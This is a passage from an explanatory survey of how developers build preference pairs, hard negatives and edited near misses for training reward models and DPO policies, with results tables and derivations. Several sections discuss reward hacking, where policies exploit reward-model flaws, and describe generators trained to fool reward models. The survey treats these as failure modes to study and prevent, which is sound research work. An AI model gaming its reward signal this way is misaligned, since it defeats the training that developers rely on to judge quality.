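They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and UltraFeedback, which contains chatbot answers graded by GPT-4. For the first two datasets, they trained the teacher on half of the human-labelled pairs and used the prompts from the other half to make the new pairs. For TL;DR, they also report results for two simpler ways of choosing pairs.

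| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs | Win rate of its best-of-64 choice |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs from N = 2 | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best of N against a random answer | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best of N against worst of N | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The last column shows how often a separately trained preference model preferred the reward model's choice to a single ordinary answer from the policy. With N = 2, the method slightly harmed the reward model. In that setting, the teacher has to label every pair of samples, however close they are, and the student learns the teacher's mistakes. As N grew, the labels became more accurate, as judged by GPT-4, and the student surpassed the teacher's starting data.

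Pace and colleagues report an accuracy gain of up to about 2.3%, compared with about 1% that earlier work found from doubling the human data. The rise from 70.9% to 72.5% is 1.6 percentage points, or 2.3% in relative terms, so the advantage would be smaller if the earlier figure was in points. In their own, more direct comparison, adding West-of-N pairs helped at least as much as adding the same number of human-labelled pairs. They suggest this is because the human pairs compare answers from other models, which teaches the reward model about text it won't have to score.

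Filtering by confidence further improved accuracy and the best-of-N choices. Filtering by likelihood did less for accuracy on the human pairs but also helped the reward model choose better answers from the policy's own samples.

Repeating the whole process gave similar results. After reinforcement learning, the new policy wrote fresh answers and the latest reward model served as the next teacher. The gains in accuracy on human-labelled pairs shrank, but the best-of-N choices kept improving. The human test pairs are off-policy, meaning other models wrote the answers, so they measure a reward model's usefulness less well as the policy changes. The continued improvement in best-of-N choices is encouraging for a few rounds, but errors can build up over many rounds of self-training.

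### What the theorem guarantees

Pace and colleagues also prove a lower bound on label quality. Let $P^*$ be the true preference probability and suppose that the teacher's probability is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, for any prompt and any two answers. Let $b$ and $w$ be the best and worst answers that the teacher selects, and let $y$ and $y'$ be any other pair. Then

$$P^*(b\succ w)\;\ge\;P_\theta(b\succ w)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;P_\theta(y\succ y')-\varepsilon\;\ge\;P^*(y\succ y')-2\varepsilon$$

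The first and last steps use the bound on the teacher's error. The middle step holds because the teacher selected the pair it was most confident about. If the true preference is certain for some pair, so that $P^*(y\succ y')=1$, the selected label is correct with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$. The result applies in the limit as N grows, when the pool contains every answer the policy could write.

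The bound is 0.90 when $\varepsilon=0.05$ and drops to chance level, 0.50, when $\varepsilon=0.25$. For larger $\varepsilon$, it is below chance.

Both assumptions are questionable. Some prompts have no pair of answers that everyone would rank the same way, particularly when the policy nearly always answers well. If the clearest possible pair would split annotators 90 to 10, the bound with $\varepsilon=0.05$ drops from 0.90 to 0.80.

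The assumption about the teacher's error is harder to defend. Here $\varepsilon$ is the teacher's largest error on any pair, so a small average error isn't enough. Reward models that overrate apologies or missing punctuation make large errors on a few unusual texts, and picking the highest-scoring answer tends to select those texts. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that the teacher scores very highly. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is 0.1% with a single sample, 6.2% with a pool of 64 and 63% with a pool of 1,000. Whenever the flaw appears, the flawed answer becomes the "best" one and the student learns to prefer it. The confidence filter doesn't remove these pairs, because the teacher's confidence in them is high. Similarly, a good answer that the teacher badly underrates becomes the negative.

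Pace and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none up to N = 64. But if the problem affected only a small percentage of pairs, the cleaner labels on the rest could hide it.

### Easy pairs with reliable labels

West-of-N pairs the best and worst of a model's sampled answers to a prompt, which is almost the opposite of hard negative mining. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 answers are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random answers. By the teacher's scores, these are the easiest pairs in the pool, and they contribute little to the gradient when the student already ranks them correctly by a wide gap.

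Even so, pairs with the worst of N as the negative worked better than harder pairs. On-policy text alone can't explain the gain, because all three kinds of added data in the table are the policy's own text and two of them lowered accuracy. A random answer is a harder negative than the worst of N, and it gave the lowest accuracy. Using the confidence filter to remove the closest remaining pairs also helped. The most likely explanation is that wide gaps between answers make the labels reliable, and that this matters more than difficulty when a model does the labelling.

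Hard pairs can be valuable when their labels don't come from the model's own ranking. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a separate, already trained model to measure the score gap between the two answers in each pair of four existing preference datasets. They trained reward models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. On RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, these models beat models trained on a random 10% by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points for all four datasets, but for three of the four they scored lower overall than models trained on all the data.

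Training on hard pairs also changed what the reward models were good at. With the Skywork dataset, hard pairs gave 77.9% accuracy on difficult chat questions, compared with 68.9% for the full data, but only 61.4% on reasoning, compared with 83.5%. Training on a random 10% of the data gave 63.4% on reasoning, so most of that loss came from using less data.

The difference from West-of-N is where the labels came from. In the datasets that Qi and colleagues used, people or other models had already chosen the better answer, so a small gap did not mean that the label was a guess. In West-of-N, the teacher supplies both the gap and the label, so a small gap means that the label is uncertain. Pace and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fits this explanation, in which removing low-confidence pairs from human-labelled data made reward models worse. They suggest that close pairs are still useful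 if people label them, although having less data may also have made the models worse.

Another reason to want harder pairs is that a reward model's errors matter most among the best answers, as *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper assumes that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the reward model's scores have the same spread but may be in the wrong order. After RLHF with penalty coefficient $\lambda$, the policy writes answers with score $u$ in proportion to $e^{u/\lambda}$. If $\lambda=0.2$, the top tenth of the score range makes up 40% of the policy's answers and the bottom half makes up 8%. Confusing good answers with excellent ones would therefore do much more harm than confusing bad answers with terrible ones.

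Best-against-worst pairs never compare two answers from the top of the same pool. Zhang and colleagues tested comparisons between good answers with a different kind of reward model, a checklist of criteria that GPT-4.1 writes for each prompt. GPT-4.1 then improved the checklist by comparing two answers from another model. The checklist's accuracy on pairs of good answers rose from 40.3% to 45.8% when both answers came from a strong model, but only to 42.2% when both came from a weaker one. (These figures are low partly because ties counted as errors.) This evidence is indirect because a checklist isn't a trained reward model. West-of-N also improved best-of-64 choices, which suggests that a reward model learns something about good answers from easy pairs.

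### On-policy and off-policy pairs for reward models

West-of-N changes both the labels and the source of the text. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied only the source in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They trained five reward models for the same policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Across the five, the share of prompts with pairs sampled from the policy ranged from 0% to 100%, and the remaining prompts had pairs written by other models. One fixed, high-quality reward model labelled all the pairs and served as the ground truth.

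| Share of on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

Reward models were thus better at judging the kind of text they had trained on. Going from 75% to 100% on-policy pairs raised scores on the policy's answers by only 0.4 points and lowered them on other text by 10 points. Performance on other text could matter because reinforcement learning moves the policy away from its starting point. The result supports mixing the two sources, as West-of-N does.

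The last column measures how widely the scores differ among answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that when this variance is low, the policy improves slowly, because the scores barely distinguish its answers. To demonstrate this, they squeezed the true scores closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. In their experiments, reward models that were accurate on other models' text but not on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

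Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 5,000 medical prompts. They sampled one set of answer pairs from the starting policy and another from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used GPT-4.1 to pick the better answer in each pair. They trained a reward model on each set, then trained a policy against each reward model. With the starting policy's pairs, the final policy won 26.8% of comparisons with a stronger model and scored 0.304 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. With Gemini's pairs, it won 22.4% and scored 0.280.

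Combining both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the off-policy pairs taught the model superficial features that appeal to a judge model. The combined set was also twice as large, which may explain some of the increase in win rate.

### Which answer to reject when training a policy

Most studies of which answer to reject train policies with DPO, and their results don't automatically apply to reward models. The DPO loss is

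$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the change in each answer's log-probability, times $\lambda$, in place of a score. A reward model only has to rank the two answers, but a policy also learns to write like the preferred one.

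*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) finds that the preferred answer matters much more than the rejected one. The paper measures performance by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the policy's answers with reference answers. At a similar quality gap between preferred and rejected answers, better preferred answers raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected answers raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

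They also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers, and the two are drawn independently, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{p^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

If $\lambda=1$ and the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the starting model, then $p^-$ and $\pi_0$ cancel, and the best policy reproduces the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues tested a related case, in which high-quality preferred answers from another source stayed fixed and the rejected ones were continually drawn from the current policy. These self-generated negatives added little to fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. The win rate was 37.6% with them and 35.8% without them on UltraFeedback prompts, and 19.0% and 18.7% on a smaller dataset.

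Negatives matter more when both answers come from the policy. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew up to 400 answers per prompt in *Finding the Sweet Spot* and found that as the number of samples grew, pairing the best answer with the worst stopped helping and often did harm. To find out why, they marked seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. For each of four models, they trained one policy on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points, for a total of 84 policies.

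The best pairing was usually a preferred answer from two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one from two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than the usual method. Rejecting an answer from one standard deviation *above* the mean gave only 34.6%, which suggests that a negative can be too close to the preferred answer. It can also be too far away. Pairs of the best and worst answers had the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

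Their practical rule is to use the best of all the samples as the preferred answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With 400 samples, this gave a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when they rejected the worst of all 400. They describe the worst of five as an approximation of the point two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, however, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the best range for taking negatives may be fairly broad.

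Changing only the rejected answer made this seven-point difference, far more than the 0.8 to 1.4 points that Pan and colleagues found. This is probably because Xiao and colleagues took the preferred answers from the policy itself. The policy learns little new from such answers, so more depends on their contrast with the rejected ones. The worst of 400 answers may also be a failure so rare that the policy doesn't need to unlearn it.

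Other studies of policies mostly favour wide gaps. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), policies trained on 5,000 pairs with gaps of at least three grades met 83.2% of the constraints in one test, compared with 80.9% for the same number of pairs with gaps of one grade. The paper attributes this to label noise, since a judge's mistakes are less likely to reverse a wide gap. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also reports better results from easy pairs and warns of a problem specific to policies. When two answers are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the one it should promote.

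The argument for narrow gaps is based on the gradient weights. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that clearer prompts improve even the worst sampled answers, which narrows the gap and makes each pair more informative. Qi and colleagues provide some support for narrow gaps. On all four datasets, policies trained on their hardest 10% of pairs had length-adjusted win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than those trained on a random 10%. As with their reward models, the labels didn't come from the model that measured the gap.

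It is risky to assume that results for policies carry over to reward models. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which policies did about equally well whether the best answer was paired with the worst sample or a random one. But West-of-N's reward model was three points less accurate with a random negative than with the worst one.

### On-policy pairs for training policies

A policy's own answers are often the better choice for DPO too. In *CroCo* (2026), training a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model on its own pairs improved results in 10 of 14 settings. When the model was trained on another model's pairs instead, the gains over the starting model never exceeded 1.7 points and were often close to zero.

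A model can sometimes learn more from a stronger model's answers than from its own. According to *InCo-DPO* (2025), a basic fine-tuned Mistral model learned more from pairs written by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been trained more extensively, did better with their own. Even a weak policy's best answer may not be worth imitating, and ranking its samples more carefully can't improve that answer.

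Mixing the policy's own answers with those of other models often works well. *AIR* (2025) compares several mixtures of four answers from the policy and four from outside models. The best mixture paired one of the policy's answers with each of the outside ones. It beat pairs from outside models alone by 1.38 points and pairs from the policy alone by 2.56. Pan and colleagues found that making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

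*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that on-policy pairs help mostly on tasks with objectively right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

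## Turning good answers into near misses by editing

Developers can make a negative by taking a good answer and damaging it in one respect. The result is a near miss because it has almost the same content, length and style as the original. If the edit works as intended, the developers know which answer is worse and why. When they instead use a policy's worst sample as the negative, they don't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is.

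Suppose a user asks, "How do I soft-boil an egg, and what can I eat with it? I can't have dairy." A good answer is "Boil it for six minutes, cool it in cold water, and eat it with toast and olive oil." Here are three ways to turn this answer into a negative.

| Change | Resulting negative | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| A rule replaces a number | "Boil it for sixteen minutes, cool it in cold water, and eat it with toast and olive oil." | The cooking time matters |
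| A language model breaks one constraint | "Boil it for six minutes, cool it in cold water, and eat it with toast and butter." | The answer has to fit the prompt, since butter is wrong only for this user |
| The answer moves to another question | The original answer, word for word, in reply to "How do I poach an egg?" | A correct and fluent answer is no use if it answers something else |

For the poaching question, the preferred response is a real answer about poaching.

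Rules can also swap one entity for a similar one or delete a condition, and they need almost no compute. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 22,000 pairs of image captions by rule in ten seconds on one processor core. But rules are applied regardless of meaning. Changing six minutes to seven, for example, leaves an acceptable answer mislabelled as a negative. A language model can make a change that matters, but may also alter the wording or length. Developers can also train a generator to make edits that fool the reward model, and matched prompts apply the same idea to harm classifiers.

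### Damaged agent records in Plan-RewardBench

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of edit to build Plan-RewardBench, a test for reward models that judge AI agents. Each of its 1,171 items contains two trajectories for the same task. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results.

About 70% of the trajectories are natural. Agents built on several models attempted each task repeatedly, and some attempts went wrong. Another 8% come from rules that drop a constraint, get a budget wrong, replace an entity with a similar one, or make the agent repeat a failed tool call unchanged. The other 22% are minimal edits, where a language model takes one of the highest-scoring trajectories and adds a single fault, such as following a constraint the user has since changed. The model rewrites only the text the user sees and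 leaves the tool calls and outputs unchanged.

Wang and colleagues discarded an edited trajectory if it accidentally contradicted the tool outputs, changed the user's request, or had a format or length that revealed the edit. A panel of language models then graded every trajectory, and a separate check directly compared the two trajectories in each pair. Human annotators who reviewed 291 pairs mostly agreed with each other about which trajectory was better.

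Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best reward model that returns a single score, with 70 billion parameters, reached 69.2%, and five others scored between 53% and 67%. The best language model acting as a judge, Qwen-Plus, reached 70.0%. Accuracy varied greatly by task. GPT-5 got 84.8% on deciding when an agent should refuse a request, but only 45.8% on the hardest multi-turn planning tasks. The single-score models got 49% to 59% on the refusal task. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

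Controlling for length worked well in most categories, except refusals, where the rejected trajectories were on average nearly twice as long as the chosen ones. That set has only 51 pairs, so a few very long trajectories could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues don't give separate results for natural errors, rule-based damage and minimal edits, so it is unclear which are hardest to detect.

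They also tested whether evaluators that score well on Plan-RewardBench make better choices in use. Five evaluators each picked one of four attempts by another agent on BFCL, a test of tool use. Taking the first attempt gave a score of 48.7, and letting Qwen-Plus choose raised it to 55.1. A judge that had scored only 51% on Plan-RewardBench did no better than random choice.

*HARVE* (2026) used 1,203 good answers paired with "hacked" versions, and also found that eight reward models failed severely on some of the 13 kinds of hack. The paper proposes using a few such pairs to adjust a reward model's final scoring layer without retraining, so that the score responds less to features of hacked answers.

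### Wrong final answers as a reference point

Process reward models need a label for every step of a solution. A common automatic method has a language model continue from each step several times and counts how often it reaches the correct final answer. This takes a lot of computation. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, propose a cheaper method called CPMI, which uses only the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible final answers:

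$$r_i=\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $s_i$ is the step, $A$ is the correct answer and $\tilde A_1,\dots,\tilde A_M$ are wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the correct answer and halves that of each wrong one, its score is $\log 2+\log 2=1.39$. If it doubles the probability of every answer, its score is zero, because the correct answer hasn't become more likely relative to the wrong ones.

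The wrong answers act as hard negatives in this calculation, but the reward model never trains on them directly. Lee and colleagues sample four wrong answers from the language model, so these reflect mistakes it really makes. If the model keeps answering an easy problem correctly, they edit its answer instead, for example by reversing a sign or changing an operator. Their prompt for generating wrong answers also suggests using a mistaken intermediate result or a number that is off by 1, 2 or 10%. Such small edits are safe in mathematics, where a problem usually has one known answer and any other number is wrong, but they would be risky for boiling times, where a slightly different number may also be right.

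Training on the wrong answers was essential. With only the correct-answer term, the reward model did worse than chance, scoring a correct step above an incorrect one 41.9% of the time, compared with 76.5% with both terms. When the two reward models each chose among eight solutions to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, the one trained without wrong answers had an accuracy of 41.6%, and the one trained with them had an accuracy of 50.4%.

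CPMI took 84% less time than the standard labelling method and distinguished correct from incorrect steps about as well. Using one wrong answer worked about as well as using four. These results are good evidence for including wrong answers but not for making them hard, because Lee and colleagues did not compare sampled wrong answers with edited ones, or plausible ones with arbitrary ones.

### Later steps in the wrong place

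Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, make negatives by moving steps instead of editing them. They wanted to stop process reward models from accepting plausible mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used model, accepted 69% of the incorrect steps in the PRMBench test. They attribute this partly to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset, 73% of the steps are correct even though only 14% of the complete solutions are.

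The labels in PRM800K give about 26,000 pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same earlier steps. The PRISM method adds pairs in which the rejected step comes from later in the same solution. For a quadratic equation, the rejected step might state a root before the algebra that leads to it. This brings the total to about 220,000 without new human labelling. Agrawal and colleagues preferred this to synthetic edits, which can introduce superficial artifacts that a model may exploit.

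They then scored all the pairs with the existing reward model, dropped those it ranked in the wrong order, and trained on the rest, moving from wide score gaps to narrow ones. About 132,000 pairs remained, with gaps of at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agrawal and colleagues argue that misranked pairs are usually too difficult to learn from reliably. Dropping misranked pairs removes the model's worst errors along with mislabelled negatives.

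| Training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| 12,000 filtered pairs without moved steps | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| 132,000 pairs, with each step labelled right or wrong separately | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| 132,000 pairs, with the steps compared (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

Adding the moved steps accounts for most of the drop in accepted mistakes and most of the rise in rejected correct steps. It contributes little to the overall score. The moved steps helped only when the loss compared the two steps in each pair.

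Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how developers use the scores. Suppose a scorer accepts a fraction $a$ of correct solutions and $b$ of incorrect ones, and best-of-N sampling picks at random among the accepted solutions. If a fraction $p$ of the policy's solutions is correct, then for large N the accuracy approaches

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that accepting mistakes puts a ceiling on accuracy, while rejecting correct solutions only requires more samples. The second claim is true only if the scorer accepts no mistakes. Otherwise, the ceiling depends on the ratio $a/b$, and rejecting correct solutions lowers the ceiling too. In the table, PRISM still does better, raising this ratio from about 1.4 to 1.9. If the same rates applied to whole solutions and a fifth of them were correct, the ceiling would rise from 26% to 32%.

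Results on other tests were mixed. A small policy trained against PRISM solved 42.5% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for a policy trained against the original model, but it did slightly worse on two harder benchmarks. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, PRISM's F1 score rose by 0.6 points on the easiest set and fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points on the other three.

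Some of the moved steps may not be wrong. A later step can come early if it doesn't depend on the steps it skips. Suppose a solution calculates a rectangle's area, then its perimeter, and then adds the two numbers. The addition can't come first, but the perimeter could come before the area. A pair that rejects the perimeter step only teaches the reward model to reward an arbitrary order. The skipped work may also be too simple to need writing out. Many readers would accept going straight from $x^2-5x+6=0$ to "$x=2$ or $x=3$", and penalising this would teach the reward model to score short solutions lower.

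Agrawal and colleagues do not report checking how many of their negatives are acceptable in this way. Labeling acceptable steps as negatives could help explain why PRISM rejects more correct steps, but a general fall in scores would have the same effect. A useful check would test whether each moved step follows from the problem and the earlier steps alone.

### Changing quality and style separately

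An older way to misplace text is to borrow whole answers from other prompts. *RRM* (2024) does this to separate signals that depend on the prompt from artifacts that don't, such as length and formatting. A long, polished answer to one question becomes the rejected answer to another, so polish no longer predicts which answer is preferred. This is the existing method that Bukharin and colleagues found effective.

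If the only negatives are answers borrowed from other questions, a reward model can learn to score answers only by topic, as with the egg data filled with answers to unrelated questions. Li and colleagues show this for a simplified case where every topic has the same share of correct answers. In that case, the best possible scorer gives correct and incorrect answers on the same topic equal scores.

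Edits that reverse whether an answer is correct, without changing its topic, can teach the difference between correct and incorrect answers, provided that most of the originals are correct. If the original always counts as the preferred answer, editing an incorrect one produces a reversed label. This limits the score gap just as other reversed labels do, to 2.2 if 90% of the originals are correct.

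*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, a method that combines edits with misplaced answers. A language model first lists what makes an answer to the prompt good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then makes a good answer worse in one of these respects, or a poor answer better in one. The better version in each pair is the preferred answer.

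CROME also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. The loss for such a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the score gap. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2 in either direction. Suppose an edit makes the egg answer less complete by deleting the advice about cold water. The edited answer is also shorter, so the reward model might simply learn to prefer length. If the question is about the capital of Peru, both answers are useless, and the tie penalises any preference for the longer one. In principle, a reward model could get around this by recognising irrelevant answers and ignoring length only for those.

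Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with RRM and with ordinary training, using UltraFeedback data. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss:

| Starting model | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

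CROME's largest advantage over RRM was in safety, where it scored 84.1% to RRM's 73.1% with Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM did better on difficult chat questions, with 69.2% to CROME's 65.8%. Some of CROME's gain may come from knowledge in the editing model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. That is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because CROME still beat RRM by 2.6 points in a related setting when the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT did the editing.

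CROME's filter does the opposite of PRISM's, keeping the edited pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or is unsure about. This concentrates training on hard negatives, but also on failed edits that didn't make the answer worse. The good results suggest failed edits weren't common enough to cancel out the benefit.

### Why detecting edits isn't enough

Li and colleagues tested edited negatives on image captions and found a clear failure. Their reward model is a single linear layer on top of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that stays fixed during training. In most of their experiments, it learns to score human-written captions above edited copies, which they call "mined negatives" although a rule produces them. A typical edit changes a red fence to a blue one. Others shuffle the sentences or attach the end of another caption.

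Training on these edits beat training on the same number of pairs from an existing preference dataset by 2 to 5 points on two benchmarks. The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues also replaced the human captions with the policy's own, but this did not help. Each preferred caption came from the policy, and the rejected caption was an edited copy of it. The new reward model scored 68.9% on a benchmark, the same as the earlier one. But when it chose among 16 captions from the policy, its choices mentioned objects missing from the picture about as often as a random caption or the policy's single most likely caption did.

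The mined negatives did no better at this task. Reward models trained on edited human captions also failed to beat the policy's most likely caption, so the policy's writing style can't be the main problem. Another test suggests why they failed. Li and colleagues added captions with one inserted error to the pool, and every scorer ranked the original above its damaged copy at least 93% of the time. But the score gap between the two was small compared with the differences among the policy's other captions. The reward model could detect that an edit had made a caption worse, but couldn't identify the most truthful of 16 different captions.

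The edits also differed from the policy's real mistakes. Most changed colours, numbers or positions, or rearranged the text, whereas the test counted mentions of absent objects. Editing one word per caption instead of about 14 made the training pairs much harder to tell apart, but changed benchmark accuracy by less than one point. The kind of edit mattered more. Two reward models trained on different subsets of the edits scored nearly the same on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

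### Traces left by editing

A second risk is that the reward model learns signs of editing instead of quality. Li and colleagues derive the ideal score for a simplified version of their loss. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+C$$

where $p$ is the distribution of preferred captions, $q$ is the distribution of negatives and $C$ is a constant. The formula contains no separate term for truth. Anything that is more common in the originals than in the negatives raises the score, whether that is accuracy, length or a human writing style.

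In one extreme case, Li and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human captions over the policy's captions for the same images. It scored 36% on a benchmark, well below chance, and the captions it chose contained more hallucinations than randomly selected ones. They conclude that it had learned to distinguish human writing from a model's, which doesn't help when a model wrote both answers.

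Small edits reduce these differences but don't remove them. About two thirds of the edited captions were exactly as long as the originals, and the negatives were only about 5% shorter overall. Even so, scores from the 2-billion-parameter version tended to fall with length, while those from the 8-billion-parameter version tended to rise. On a part of one benchmark where length largely predicts the correct answer, the smaller version scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%.

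Edits that leave the truth unchanged can show whether a reward model responds to traces of editing, because a model that judges only truth should have no preference between the two versions. The smaller reward model had almost no preference, choosing the original 51% of the time. The larger one chose it only 29% of the time, so something other than truth was affecting its scores. A language model assigned the original a higher probability 91% of the time. Even an edit that preserves truth can therefore make text less typical, and a reward model could learn to use that difference as a shortcut.

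Developers can make such traces less useful by improving some answers and degrading others, as CROME does, so that the edited version is sometimes the better one. Including ties also helps, and every version of CROME that included some kind of tie did better than one trained only on quality edits. Paraphrases are a less reliable source of ties, because a language model that rewords an answer may accidentally change its quality.

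Li and colleagues got their best caption choices by replacing the edits with the policy's real mistakes. An automatic checker sorted the policy's outputs into right and wrong, and they trained on 3,462 of the resulting pairs. The share of captions that mentioned absent objects was 5.1 percentage points lower among the chosen captions than among the policy's most likely ones, even though the new reward model was less accurate on VL-RewardBench (61.5% compared with 67.9%). The same kind of checker supplied the caption labels and measured the improvement, so the captions may not be more accurate in other ways.

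## Training a generator to fool the reward model

Edited negatives only cover mistakes that somebody anticipated, but a reward model's worst errors may be unexpected, such as giving a high score to text without punctuation. Developers can search for these errors automatically by using the reward model's scores to steer a language model, called the generator, towards responses that the reward model gets wrong.

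The hard part is making sure that the responses are bad. A generator that learns only to write high-scoring responses is an ordinary RLHF policy, and many of its responses will be good. The generator also needs a source of information about quality other than the reward model it is trained to fool. People rarely read the responses before training, so the labels are only as accurate as this source.

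The three methods below are ordered by how closely they link the generator and the reward model, from least to most. REFORM steers an already trained policy as it generates text. Adv-RM trains a generator against a fixed reward model, then trains a new reward model on the resulting samples. APRM trains the generator and a process reward model at the same time.

### Steering a policy one token at a time

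A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, introduced, changes how the model picks each token. It takes the five most probable tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and has the reward model score the results. To find bad responses with high scores, it picks the token $y_i$ that maximises

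$$r_\theta(x,\,y_{<i}\,y_i)+\alpha\log\pi^-(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $\pi^-$ is a misaligned policy, trained on preference data with the labels swapped. The first term raises the score and the second keeps the text fluent, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. The label comes from the policy, because REFORM counts everything that the misaligned policy writes as bad.

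REFORM also searches for good responses with low scores. An ordinary, aligned policy proposes the tokens, and the search picks the one the reward model scores lowest. In one example, the search produced a refusal to help with a cyberattack, full of misspellings and stray capitals. The reward model gave it −1.21. Both original responses in the dataset helped with the attack, and they scored 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM would pair the refusal, as the preferred response, with the response that scored 2.08. That response becomes a hard negative in the new pair because it scores higher than the refusal.

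The printed formula for this search appears to contain a mistake. It picks the token that *minimises*

$$r_\theta(x,\,y_{<i}\,y_i)+\alpha\log\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

where $\pi$ is the aligned policy. Suppose that $\alpha=1$ and that two tokens both lead to a score of 1.0, but one has a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.05. The totals are 0.3 and −2.0, so the formula picks the unlikely token, which is the opposite of what a fluency term should do. The second term needs a minus sign. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, published the method at the ACL conference, and a preprint under that title still has the same sign. It may only be a misprint, and the restriction to five probable tokens limits the damage. But garbled text like the refusal above is what the printed formula would tend to produce, although steering towards low scores could produce it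 too.

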